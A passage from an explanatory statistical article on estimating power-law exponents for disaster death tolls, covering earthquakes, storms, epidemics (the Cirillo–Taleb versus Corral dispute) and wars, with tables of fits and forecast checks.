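A gap of that size is not unusual. According to a table by Goldstein and colleagues, 10% of ten-value samples drawn from a power law have a gap of more than 0.18. With so few events, only a large departure from a power law would be detectable.

In simulations with a true threshold of 100, Clauset and colleagues found that the error in the estimate of a grew quickly as they set the threshold further below 100, but slowly as they set it further above, so an analyst in doubt should choose a higher threshold. They also found that their rule needs about 1,000 events above the threshold to work well in difficult cases, far more than most disaster records contain.

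The formula a/√n treats the threshold as known, so it leaves out the uncertainty in choosing it. The bootstrap includes that uncertainty. The analyst draws a new list of the same length at random from the recorded events, allowing repeats, then chooses the threshold again and refits a. After about a thousand such lists, the spread of the estimates serves as the standard error, which can be much larger than the formula's. For terrorist attacks, Clauset and colleagues report a = 1.4 ± 0.2, based on 547 attacks above a threshold of 12, while the formula would give an error of only 0.06.

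About 35% of bootstrap lists drawn from the ten accidents would omit the one with 1,500 deaths, and about 26% would include it more than once, so the results reflect how much depends on that accident. However, no bootstrap list can contain an accident deadlier than those on record.

### Earthquakes in eight countries

Nishenko and Barton (1995), in *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities*, fitted curves to twentieth-century earthquake deaths in eight countries that accounted for most of the world's earthquake deaths. They divided each death toll by the country's population at the time, to allow for population growth, then used least squares to fit a line to the part of each cumulative curve that looked straight. They fitted the highest and lowest figures separately where sources disagreed about a death toll.

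All the exponents lie between 0.25 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.3, about the figure for China, earthquakes with ten times the deaths are only half as frequent. Nishenko and Barton estimated that an earthquake killing more than 10,000 people would strike China once in 13 years on average. Extending the line to higher death tolls gives one killing more than 100,000 every 26 years and one killing more than a million every 52. No earthquake anywhere since 1900 has killed a million people, so the line must bend somewhere, but we can't tell where from the straight stretch in the middle of the curve.

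Nishenko and Barton thought they could see the bend in the curves for Iran and Turkey, which both ended abruptly between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. They proposed that earthquakes there had already reached the largest death toll the affected regions could suffer. Many people lived in mud-brick or rubble houses, which collapse easily and kill those inside. The 1968 earthquake at Dasht-e Bayaz in Iran destroyed every building in the village and killed 74% of its inhabitants.

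This explanation is plausible, but a cut-off in a short record is weak evidence for it. Geist and Parsons (2014), in *Undersampling power-law size distributions*, drew artificial records from a pure power law with no upper limit. Some records had one or several events that looked far too large, and others seemed to run out of large events early, only because the records were short. The early cut-offs were more deceptive, because people expect a physical limit and tend to believe an apparent one. The 2023 earthquakes don't settle the question for Turkey. *GAR 2025 Hazards* (2025), a survey by the United Nations disaster risk office (UNDRR), puts the deaths there at more than 50,000, which is still within the range where the old curve ended.

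A curve can flatten because small disasters have become rarer, even if large ones are no more common. Between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the exponent fell from about 0.4 to about 0.3 or a little less in both Italy and China. In Italy, small deadly earthquakes became rarer while large ones continued as before, whereas in China large ones became more common. Japan's exponent hardly changed, from 0.31 to 0.34, although its largest disasters became smaller, except for the 1923 Kanto earthquake.

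### The whole world, and the deadliest earthquakes

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti estimated the worldwide exponent of 0.51 by maximum likelihood, with a standard error of 0.05, from earthquakes that killed more than 1,000 people between 1900 and 2013. An error of that size implies about 100 such earthquakes, so the estimate is much more reliable than the one for the ten accidents. The data end before the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, which killed about 62,000 people, but adding them would lower a by less than 0.01.

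Pooling countries cannot explain why this figure is higher than those for the eight countries. The slope of a sum of straight-line F-N curves is always a weighted average of the individual slopes, so pooling curves with exponents between 0.25 and 0.46 would give an exponent in that range. The fitting method, the scaling by population and the countries outside the eight may each explain part of the difference. The threshold for including an earthquake probably matters most, since Nishenko and Barton included those with as few as ten deaths.

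Estimates limited to the deadliest earthquakes are higher still. Knopoff and Sornette (1995), in *Earthquake Death Tolls*, found a = 1.0 ± 0.3 for those of the twentieth century. A cruder calculation with newer figures gives a similar result. UNDRR counts 12 earthquakes since 1900 with at least 50,000 deaths. Six of them killed more than 100,000, including the Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004, with about 228,000 deaths, and the Haiti earthquake of 2010, with about 160,000. Doubling the death toll therefore halves the frequency, which gives a = 1, but with only 12 events the 95% range runs from 0.3 to 2.2.

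The exponent thus rises from about 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 1 as the threshold rises, as expected when fitting straight lines to a curve that bends downward. The estimates at the highest thresholds are too imprecise to prove that the curve bends, since 1.0 ± 0.3 is less than two standard errors from 0.51. But they cover the death tolls that matter most for expected deaths, and they do not support the very flat lines fitted to the middle of the national curves. Knopoff and Sornette also found a clear maximum in deaths as a share of national population, and concluded that simply extending the power law gives at best an upper bound on the risk.

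### How the earthquake forecasts turned out

Nishenko and Barton published average return periods for earthquakes killing more than 10,000 people, based on populations in 1990. The nearly 31 years from the start of 1996 to August 2026 are long enough for a rough test of these estimates.

| Country | a | Forecast return period (years) | Expected in 31 years | Happened since 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
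| China | 0.28–0.32 | 13 | 2.4 | 1 (2008) |
| Japan | 0.34–0.36 | 29 | 1.1 | 1 (2011) |
| Italy | 0.25–0.27 | 33 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Iran | 0.28–0.29 | 11 | 2.8 | 1 (2003) |
| Peru | 0.44–0.46 | 33 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Turkey | 0.30–0.32 | 12 | 2.6 | 2 (1999, 2023) |
| Chile | 0.25–0.26 | 40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| India | 0.26–0.27 | 40 | 0.8 | 1 (2001) |
| All eight | | | 12.3 | 6 |

The 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, China, killed about 87,600 people. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan killed 19,295, according to Jo and Ko's *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster* (2014), and the 2001 earthquake in Gujarat, India, killed about 20,000, according to Gulf News' *Top 10 deadliest earthquakes of the 21st century*. Chile's 2010 earthquake was one of the strongest ever measured, at magnitude 8.8, but killed only 523 people, according to Associated Press' *After Venezuela earthquakes, here are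 some of the deadliest in Latin America* (2026). None of the eight countries added to the count in the first part of 2026. Japan is the only one of them in Deutsche Welle's *Seis terremotos que han cimbrado al mundo en 2026* (2026), which covers major earthquakes up to August. A July earthquake in Japan had killed 13 people when Euronews published *13 people found dead after 7.1 magnitude quake hits southwestern Japan* (2026).

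Six of these disasters happened, half as many as the forecast implied. If the forecast rates had been right, the chance of six or fewer would have been about 4%. The chance rises to 8% if India's deaths in the 2004 tsunami, caused by an earthquake off Indonesia, are counted as a seventh event. Populations have grown since 1990, so the forecast should, if anything, have been too low.

This shortfall is weak evidence about the slope. A return period of 13 years means seven or eight such events in a century, so the forecasts for China, Iran and Turkey mostly reflect how often these disasters had already happened. They relied on the future resembling the past, but sturdier buildings may have made such disasters rarer. The shortfall could also be due to luck. Testing the slope properly would require forecasts of disasters that kill 100,000 or a million people, which no one could check within a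 lifetime.

Holzer and Savage (2013), in *Global earthquake fatalities and population*, forecast larger disasters without relying on the slope. They found that the frequency of earthquakes with more than 50,000 deaths had risen in proportion to world population. They therefore predicted 20.5 ± 4.3 such earthquakes in the twenty-first century, compared with 7 in the twentieth, if the population reaches 10.1 billion by 2100. The five since 2000 are close to the predicted rate, but four of them came before the forecast. At the forecast's average rate, about 2.7 more should have followed in the next 13 years, and only one did. If that rate were correct, a shortfall this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

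### Storms, floods and tornadoes

Nishenko and Barton also compared four kinds of disaster in the United States, again by least squares, and found two distinct groups.

| US disaster | a | Return period, 10 deaths (years) | Return period, 1,000 deaths (years) | 1,000-death events expected in 31 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.4–0.6 | 9 | 67 | 0.5 |
| Hurricanes | 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 16 | 1.9 |
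| Floods | 1.3–1.4 | 0.5 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Tornadoes | 1.3–1.4 | 0.3 | 167 | 0.2 |

Floods and tornadoes kill at least ten people several times as often as hurricanes do. The curves cross at about 100 deaths, and hurricanes that kill at least 1,000 people are more than ten times as frequent as floods or tornadoes that do. Ranking these hazards by how often they kill therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by their worst events.

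Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,000 people in 2005. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017, also did if the count includes US territories and uses the later official estimate of 2,975 deaths rather than the original 64. No earthquake, flood or tornado in the United States has killed 1,000 people since 1995. This record fits the forecasts, but a single hurricane would fit many other forecasts too, and under these forecasts the chance of no such earthquake, flood or tornado was nearly one in two. The 250-year figure for floods is especially uncertain because the flood data came from annual reports for 1986 to 1993.

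Exponents like these are also quoted outside earthquake research. *Rah Power Laws*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes 0.58 for hurricane deaths and 0.41 for earthquake deaths, without margins of error, in a discussion of which catastrophes deserve the most worry.

The tornado estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests. Jo and Ko analysed US tornadoes from 1970 to 2011 and found a density exponent of about 2 for deaths and injuries, which puts a at about 1, on the dividing line, rather than at 1.3 or 1.4. For property damage from the same tornadoes, they found a flatter curve, with a of about 0.5.

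Jo and Ko also built a simple model to explain such slopes. A tornado crosses a map of towns and farmland in a straight line, and the damage is the sum of everything in its path. Track lengths follow one power law and the population at each place follows another. Over most of the range they studied, the tail of the damage has the flatter of the two slopes. A hazard can therefore have a flat F-N curve because it varies enormously in size or because people crowd into a few large cities. The model assumes that a tornado harms the same share of people wherever it strikes, and Jo and Ko acknowledge that they would have to relax this assumption to explain the difference between deaths and property damage.

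For storms worldwide, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti found a = 0.65 ± 0.03 above 100 deaths, using the same method and period as for earthquakes. The small error implies a sample of nearly 500 storms. That error does not account for any change in the exponent between 1900 and 2013, and there are signs that the exponent did change.

Chavez-Demoulin, Jondeau and Mhalla (2021), in *Climate-Related Disasters and the Death Toll*, fitted a model to 60 years of data in which the tail index, 1/a, could change with regional income. The index fell as income rose for floods, storms and landslides, so their F-N curves became steeper. In South Asia, the tail index for storms was above 1 early in the period, so a was below 1, but the index then dropped. Worldwide, the average number of deaths per recorded storm, adjusted for population growth, fell from 2,585 in 1960–1979 to 108 in 2000–2019.

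Better warnings, shelters and buildings could plausibly explain much of this, but the evidence is less clear than it looks. The researchers ruled out in advance any version of the model in which disasters became deadlier as countries grew richer, so their analysis could not have found that result. Recorded storms also rose from 25 to 102 a year, probably partly because small storms were better reported. Including more small storms lowers the average death toll and steepens the lower part of the curve, even if just as many people die.

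Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025), in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, obtained a much steeper slope for Europe. They pooled deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023 and fitted the 67 entries above a threshold of 418 deaths. The tail index was 0.49, with a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.91. This corresponds to an F-N slope of about -2, with a range of -1.1 to -5.9, all steeper than -1.

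One reason is how the data define an event. The 2003 heatwave killed nearly 75,000 people across Europe, but the data record deaths by day and country, and the largest entry is 20,089 deaths in Italy. Splitting the heatwave shortens the tail, just as splitting an explosion into two did in the invented record.

The choice of formula matters even more. Pacifici et al. and Chavez-Demoulin et al. both use the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard tool of extreme value theory. It has a second parameter, a scale, which allows the F-N curve to bend near the threshold before it straightens out, so the tail index gives the slope only at the far right. On the European curve, the local slope corresponds to an exponent of 0.24 at the threshold of 418 deaths, about 1.2 at 5,000 deaths and 1.8 at 20,000.

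A single straight line fitted by maximum likelihood to data with that distribution, starting at the same threshold, would have an exponent of about 0.6. So one paper could report a = 0.6 and another a = 2 for the same European disasters, on opposite sides of the dividing value of 1. The exponent of 2 describes death tolls in the tens of thousands, of which the record contains hardly any.

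## Testing whether the tail is really a straight line, with epidemics

Maximum likelihood gives a slope for any list of death tolls, even if the tail is not straight. Testing whether a power law describes the tail requires separate checks, and the epidemic record has produced the most open argument about them.

Cirillo and Taleb's disputed list contains 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death, entered at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of all the deaths on the list. Adding the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza brings the share to 74%.

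### The generalised Pareto fit

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution rather than a straight line. Under this distribution, the share of events above the threshold that kill N or more people is

(1 + xi × (N − N_min) / beta)^(−1/xi)

Beta is the scale, which sets the bend near the threshold, and xi is the tail index. If xi is zero, the curve is an exponential. If xi is negative, the curve ends at a largest possible death toll. Statisticians favour this formula because of a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the values above a high enough threshold come close to this form. Ghosh and Resnick (2009) set out the theorem in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*. The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be.

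The 25 epidemics above a threshold of about 200,000 deaths gave xi = 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, and beta = 1.17 million deaths. The local exponent on the fitted curve is 0.17 at 200,000 deaths, 0.40 at a million and 0.59 at ten million, and it approaches 0.62 only at much larger death tolls. A straight line fitted by maximum likelihood to the same epidemics has a = 0.40 ± 0.08. So most of the gap between Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62 and Corral's 0.34 comes from the choice of formula.

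Two standard errors either side of 1.62 give a range of 0.58 to 2.66 for xi, or 0.38 to 1.7 for a. The range includes curves with slopes steeper than -1, for which the mean would be finite even without a cap. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge in a footnote that more data could lead to that result. They prefer to treat the mean as infinite because of two of their plots, so their choice depends on how reliable those plots are.

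### Goodness of fit

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a record departs from a fitted curve by more than chance would explain. The analyst fits a power law and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the curve and the data. The analyst then generates a thousand or more artificial records from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the largest gap between each record and its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial records with a larger gap than the real one. A common rule is to reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

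*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reports a similar test on the same 72 epidemics. A straight line fitted above 33,100 deaths covers 43 of them, with a = 0.344 and p = 0.20. A log-normal fitted from 1,000 deaths covers all 72, with p = 0.94.

These p-values are not directly comparable, so the log-normal's higher value is not clear evidence that it fits better. Corral's method chooses the lowest threshold at which p reaches 0.20, so the line's p-value of 0.20 mostly reflects this stopping rule. The log-normal also has two adjustable parameters, while the line has one.

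The log-normal describes 29 epidemics that the straight line has to leave out. However, unrecorded small epidemics would also bend the left-hand end of the curve downward, so the log-normal may fit well partly because the record is incomplete.

A high p-value is weak support for any curve when there are few events. With samples of 100 or fewer, simulated log-normal and even exponential data typically pass the test for a power law. The test is also insensitive to the far right of the curve, where the fitted and observed shares are both close to zero and so cannot differ by much.

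### Comparing two curves directly

A likelihood-ratio test compares two fitted curves by how probable each makes the recorded death tolls. The analyst takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods and compares it with the size of its random fluctuations. A result well away from zero favours one curve, but if the result is near zero, the data cannot distinguish between the curves, which a separate p-value for each curve would not show.

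Some alternative distributions include the power law as a special case. A power law with an exponential cut-off has an extra factor that makes events rapidly rarer beyond some death toll, and it becomes a plain power law as that death toll goes to infinity. A log-normal above a threshold also approaches a power law as it becomes extremely wide. These alternatives can never fit worse than the power law, so the analyst has to check whether the improvement in fit is larger than an extra parameter would produce by chance.

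Corral made this comparison using the standard deviation of ln(N/N_min) divided by its mean. This ratio should be close to 1 for a power law and lower for a log-normal. It is about 0.7 for the 25 epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths. Corral found that the log-normal did not fit significantly better than the power law for the 21 deadliest epidemics, which each killed more than about 364,000 people. With more than 21 epidemics included, the test rejected the power law at the 5% level.

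This is the best evidence in the record against a straight line starting at 33,100 deaths, but the goodness-of-fit test on the same 43 epidemics did not detect it. It is not evidence against Cirillo and Taleb's curve, which bends over the same range.

The result for the 21 largest epidemics is not evidence for a power law either. Corral used the fitted log-normal to generate artificial records, each with 72 epidemics, and repeated the test. In every record, a power law acceptably described a group of the largest epidemics. These groups ranged in size from 3 to 68 epidemics and averaged 23.

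### The two plots

Cirillo and Taleb relied on two graphical checks. One was a mean-excess plot, which shows, for each threshold, the average amount by which the events above it exceed it. On the current list, the epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths exceed that threshold by 13.8 million on average. The plot is flat for an exponential distribution and a rising straight line with a slope of xi/(1 − xi) for a generalised Pareto distribution with xi below 1. After Cirillo and Taleb left out the three most extreme points, as textbooks advise, their plot rose roughly in a straight line, which they took as a sign of a fat tail.

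Corral objected that the mean excess plot has no meaning in the case they were arguing for. If a is below 1 and the power law has no cap, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold, so no sample can estimate it. For xi = 1.62, the slope formula gives −2.6, which would be a falling line. A plot can still be drawn, because any finite list of numbers has an average, but its height depends on the few largest events. Removing the Black Death lowers the mean excess at a threshold of 200,000 deaths from 13.8 million to 8.6 million.

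Ghosh and Resnick had already proved in general that, as the sample grows, the plot approaches a straight line when xi is below 1 and a random curve, different for every sample, when xi is above 1. The analyst therefore has to know that the mean is finite (xi below 1) before using the plot.

The world's population caps the death toll, which makes the mean finite. But samples of this size would give equally erratic plots with or without the cap, because the capped and uncapped curves are practically identical across the death tolls on record.

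The other check, the maximum-to-sum plot, takes the epidemics in chronological order and divides the largest toll so far by the total so far. If the mean is finite, this ratio must eventually approach zero, because no single event can remain a fixed share of a growing total. With a below 1 and no cap, the maximum and the total grow at the same pace, and the ratio keeps fluctuating. For the epidemic record, the ratio was 0.65 after the Black Death and 0.39 at the end of the list. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that it was not approaching zero.

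The ratio can take a very long time to approach zero even when the mean is finite. Corral generated ten artificial records from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, and ordered each so that its largest epidemic took the Black Death's position in the real record, its second largest took the Plague of Justinian's, and so on. The ratio in these records also declined without reaching zero, and the real record looked like one of them. The mean-excess plots were equally hard to tell apart. Convergence is so slow for a log-normal this wide that even a million simulated epidemics left an uncertainty of about 4% in one of the averages Corral calculated.

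### A slope that changes with the threshold

In the earthquake record, the estimate of the exponent *a* increased with the threshold, as it does when a curve bends downward. Under a true power law, it would change only by chance. The table shows straight-line fits to the epidemic list at five thresholds, with the values expected from the two fitted curves.

| Threshold (deaths) | Epidemics | a, straight-line fit | Expected from log-normal | Expected from generalised Pareto |
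|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,100 | 43 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.35 | below its threshold |
| 200,000 | 25 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 18 | 0.62 ± 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 10 million | 6 | 0.76 ± 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 30 million | 4 | 1.4 ± 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Corral reported the same upward drift and argued that it counts against a fat tail, particularly since the estimate passes 1 at the highest thresholds. The drift is good evidence against a straight line starting at 33,100 deaths, but much weaker evidence against a power law that starts at a higher death toll, because the generalised Pareto curve predicts most of the same rise. The last row adds almost no evidence, because estimates from so few events tend to be too high, by about a third on average with four events, and the error is half the estimate.

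Corral also pointed out that the maximum-likelihood formula for a straight line always gives a positive tail index, so a positive result doesn't show whether the tail is a power law. This objection is sound for the plot where Cirillo and Taleb used the formula at many thresholds. Their estimate of 1.62, however, came from the generalised Pareto fit, which can give zero or a negative number, and it is about three standard errors above zero. But a log-normal as wide as Corral's has nearly the same shape over these death tolls and would often give a similar estimate.

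### Why 72 epidemics cannot settle it

We can use each fitted curve to calculate how many epidemics to expect in a record of this length.

| Deaths, at least | In the record | Straight line, a = 0.34 | Generalised Pareto | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| 10 million | 6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 million | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

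The generalised Pareto and the log-normal agree to within one epidemic in every row. One is a power law in the far tail and the other is not, but at a billion deaths they differ by about a tenth of an epidemic. Telling them apart by counting such events would take roughly a hundred records of this length. Even the straight line, which predicts 1.2 epidemics with a billion deaths, would produce none in more than a quarter of such records. (For most of the period covered, the world had fewer than a billion people.)

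Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, made the same argument about several curves that share an exponent of 0.62 but end differently near the size of the world population. Most of them are nearly identical up to a billion deaths, and Corral calculated that a record of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing a larger one. A power law with an exponential cut-off at half the world population departs from the other curves earlier, and the chance of sampling the part that differs is about 5%.

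The 1% is too low because it assumes that the slope of 0.62 holds down to 1,000 deaths. If it did, we would expect only about 0.2 epidemics with ten million deaths or more in the record, but there are six. Under the curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted, the chance is about 25%. Corral's conclusion still holds, because a single epidemic above a billion deaths would not be enough to tell which curve it came from.

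Larger datasets help show how much data a clear answer needs. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) compares a log-normal with a power law for the distances people travel. The test statistic favours the log-normal at every sample size and grows with the square root of the sample size, from 3.1 at 1,000 trips to 155 at two million. Analysts usually want a value of about 2. If epidemics differed from a power law to the same degree, 43 epidemics would give a statistic of about 0.6, and about 400 would be needed to reach 2.

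Estimating a slope is easier than identifying the type of curve. In *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions*, Sormunen, Leskelä and Saramäki (2024) tested two standard methods on partly sampled simulated data. They recovered the exponent of a power law fairly accurately. But one method, which combines the goodness-of-fit and likelihood-ratio tests, wrongly rejected many true power laws, and the other, based on extreme value theory, had trouble telling power laws from log-normals. The stricter standard they tested requires at least 50 events in the tail before a record can count as strong evidence for a power law. The epidemic record has only 43 events above Corral's threshold and 25 above Cirillo and Taleb's.

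### What remains in dispute

Cirillo and Taleb do not seem to have answered Corral point by point. Later in 2020, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo defended their general approach in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, using COVID-19 as their example. They argued against forecasting a single number for such a variable, which is a separate issue from whether the tail is log-normal.

Cirillo and Taleb disagree with Corral more about statistics than about risk. Cirillo and Taleb advise distrusting the average of past epidemics and planning for extremes. Corral agrees that a log-normal tail can carry enormous risks, and that a power law is the more cautious assumption because it gives the most extreme events a higher probability. But Corral objects that caution is a reason for choosing a curve, not evidence that the curve is right. Corral's argument is stronger here, because every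 check that Cirillo and Taleb offered gives a similar result for simulated log-normal data.

Corral sets out a theoretical argument that offers some support for a power law. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects a random number of others. If the average is below 1, outbreaks die out and large ones are exponentially rare. If it is above 1, an outbreak either dies out early or grows without limit. At exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with a = 0.5. The only obvious reason for real epidemics to sit at that point is that societies react. When deaths mount, people and governments cut contacts until the average falls to about 1, and they relax when the danger recedes.

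That mechanism would produce an exponent in the range of the fitted ones. But it is a very simple model, in which a fixed share of infected people die and everyone is equally exposed. Corral notes that adding superspreaders, people who infect many others, can raise the exponent. The argument makes a power law plausible for epidemics, but we can't use it to work out where the power law would start or end.

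### Gaps in the record, and COVID-19

The list has only one entry, the Black Death, between a smallpox epidemic in Japan in 735 and the sweating sickness in England in 1485, but it has 11 since 2008. Only two of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths are in the list's first half, which ends in 1813. Corral attributes most of these gaps to lost or uncollected records. One history of Spanish epidemics, published in 1803, includes ten with more than 10,000 deaths that the list omits.

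An unlisted epidemic with 50,000 deaths would change Corral's line and log-normal but not the generalised Pareto fit, which uses only tolls of 200,000 or more. A missing medieval epidemic with a million deaths would affect all three fits.

Many of the tolls are rough guesses. Estimates range from 25 to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian, 75 to 200 million for the Black Death and 17 to 100 million for the 1918 influenza. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of such errors by changing every toll at random by up to 20% and refitting the curve, 10,000 times. The tail index stayed above 1 every time, with a standard deviation of 0.10. This shows that moderate errors in the tolls matter little, but the estimates for 1918 differ by a factor of about six, far more than 20%. The test also doesn't address the larger uncertainty, the standard error of 0.52 that comes from having only 25 epidemics.

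They also removed one to seven epidemics at random, again 10,000 times, and the index again stayed above 1. Corral replied that random deletions cannot correct for non-random omissions. The missing epidemics are mostly small, old or far from the places where chroniclers wrote.

A better check is to repeat the analysis on a period with more complete records, as Corral did for the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, which leaves out the Black Death and COVID-19. The straight line had a = 0.33 above 13,800 deaths, and the log-normal again fitted from 1,000 deaths upwards, with p = 0.85. Dividing each toll by the world population at the time gave a = 0.35, though the log-normal's p-value fell to 0.41. The slope of the straight line is therefore fairly stable. The generalised Pareto fit depends more on the largest event. Without the Black Death, xi falls from 1.62 to about 1.38, so a rises from 0.62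 to 0.73.

Cirillo and Taleb finished their analysis in April 2020, when COVID-19 was still in its first months. They entered it at 133,500 deaths, which made it the 29th deadliest epidemic on the list and put it below their threshold. Countries eventually reported about 7 million deaths, which would rank it eighth. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, which would rank it sixth.

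| COVID-19 toll used | xi, generalised Pareto | a, generalised Pareto | a, straight line above 33,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133,500 | 1.62 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 7 million | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 15 million | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

A fiftyfold correction to one of the most closely watched epidemics in history thus barely changes the slope. A toll of 7 or 15 million deaths is large but well inside the range the list already covered. The correction also doesn't help distinguish a power law from a log-normal, since both curves allow for several epidemics of that size.

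The list also puts very different epidemics on one curve, including medieval plague, cholera carried by steamship and measles in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and it counts HIV/AIDS as one event lasting a century. Such mixing alone can make a tail look straighter. In the mobility data, a power law failed for 53% of individual travellers but only 17% of pooled samples of the same size, because pooling people with different habits hid the bend in each person's curve. Nobody can run that comparison for epidemics because most diseases have only a few entries.

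### Epidemics since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a larger record for a shorter period, with 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They knew the death toll and duration of 182, and another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people. For the remaining 105 they had only dates. They merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, and left out epidemics that were still active or that vaccines or treatments had ended. The last rule led them to drop everything after 1945.

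They measured each epidemic's intensity, which is deaths per year divided by world population, instead of total deaths. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted the 151 epidemics above a threshold of 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, or about 8,000 deaths a year at today's population. The tail index was 1.40, so a = 0.71. The usual large-sample formula, which reproduces Cirillo and Taleb's standard error, gives a standard error of about 0.20 for this tail index. A range of two standard errors either side of the index corresponds to values of a from 0.56 to 0.99, and the top of that range is just below the dividing value of 1.

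This exponent can't be used in place of those for total deaths. The third plague pandemic killed about 18.5 million people, the fifth-highest toll on Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics, but it lasted from 1855 to 1960. At under 180,000 deaths a year, it was far less intense than the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues chose intensity partly because it has no fixed upper limit, so they didn't have to decide how the curve should end near the world population.

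The larger sample makes the flat slope more credible, and random errors of up to 50% in the intensities changed the curve little. But the shape of the tail remains unsettled, because the article does not test the fit against a log-normal, and the fitted curve is close to a power law only above about 0.03 deaths per thousand per year, 30 times the threshold.

The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues kept the distribution of intensities fixed and let the yearly number change. At the rate around 1918, they would expect an epidemic as intense as that year's influenza once in 91 years. At the rate from 2000 to 2019, the expected interval rises to 400 years, with a stated 95% range of 332 to 489. For COVID-19, which killed about 3.5 million people in its first 72 weeks, they calculated a return period of 59 years.

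Those ranges are too narrow because they come only from the random changes to the recorded intensities and leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb's ±20% test left out the same uncertainty. The 400-year figure also applies a distribution from before 1945 to a world with antibiotics, vaccines and air travel.

Later work has mostly reused these fits. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives pandemic deaths as an example of a quantity with an infinite mean, citing Cirillo and Taleb, although it mentions the standard remedies of capping the distribution or thinning its far tail. Corral's 2024 paper uses the exponent of 0.62 as a working example and does not estimate a new one.

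Research on influenza has moved away from a single fixed slope. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly death rates after the main waves of each pandemic with a capped power law whose tail index can change from year to year. This allows the risk of a very deadly year to stay high after the main waves and then decline towards its usual level. If influenza behaves this way, a single slope fitted to the whole period mixes years of high and low risk and may not describe either. Because the model assumes a power law, it cannot test whether the tail follows one.

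## Checking that the past is a fair sample of the future, with wars

An F-N curve drawn from past disasters is a guide to future ones only if the events are independent and the process that produces them is stationary. Independence means that one disaster does not change the chance or the size of the next. Stationarity means that the chance of an event of any given size stays the same from year to year. British train accidents plainly fail the second condition, and there were enough of them to measure the decline. A decline would be harder to detect in wars, because the deadliest are so rare, and so much larger than the rest, that the danger could fall by half without a clear change in the record.

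### Richardson's two claims

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, argued that wars meet both conditions, with death tolls that follow a power law and new wars that begin at random, at a constant average rate. Under this model, every year has the same chance of a new war, and each war's death toll is drawn independently from the same distribution.

Clauset tested the claims on the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists between 1823 and 2003. He fitted a power law with a = 0.53 ± 0.07 to the 51 wars above the fitting threshold, and it passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.78. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The gaps between wars ranged from 0 to 18 years and were compatible with a constant rate, though the p-value of 0.13 is only just above the usual cut-off of 0.1.

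Independence is more doubtful for any particular pair of countries. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, collected 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts involving the same two states, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. If each pair clashed at the same constant rate, the gaps would follow an exponential distribution. Gaps of about 250 days to 55 years instead follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. This may only mean that some pairs clash more often than others, because pooling pairs with different steady rates would produce much the same pattern. In either case, the worldwide count can look random because it adds up many pairs that rarely fight.

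Whether wars are independent also depends on where one ends and the next begins. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, 2019) ask whether Japan's war in China from 1931 belongs to the Second World War, and whether the two world wars were active phases of a single conflict. Merging the world wars removes the most obvious case of one war leading to another, but also shortens an already short list of very large events.

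### How a heavy tail hides change

In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the four decades without a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union the "long peace". The absence of a third world war is weak evidence for the common claim that large wars became less likely after 1945.

On Clauset's fitted line, each new interstate war has a chance of about 0.9% of matching the Second World War's 16.6 million battle deaths. The Correlates of War list has 39 interstate wars that began between 1940 and 2003. If nothing had changed, the chance that none of them would reach that size is 71%. If the danger had halved, the chance would be 84%, and if it had disappeared, 100%. The record therefore favours disappearance over no change by only 1.4 to 1.

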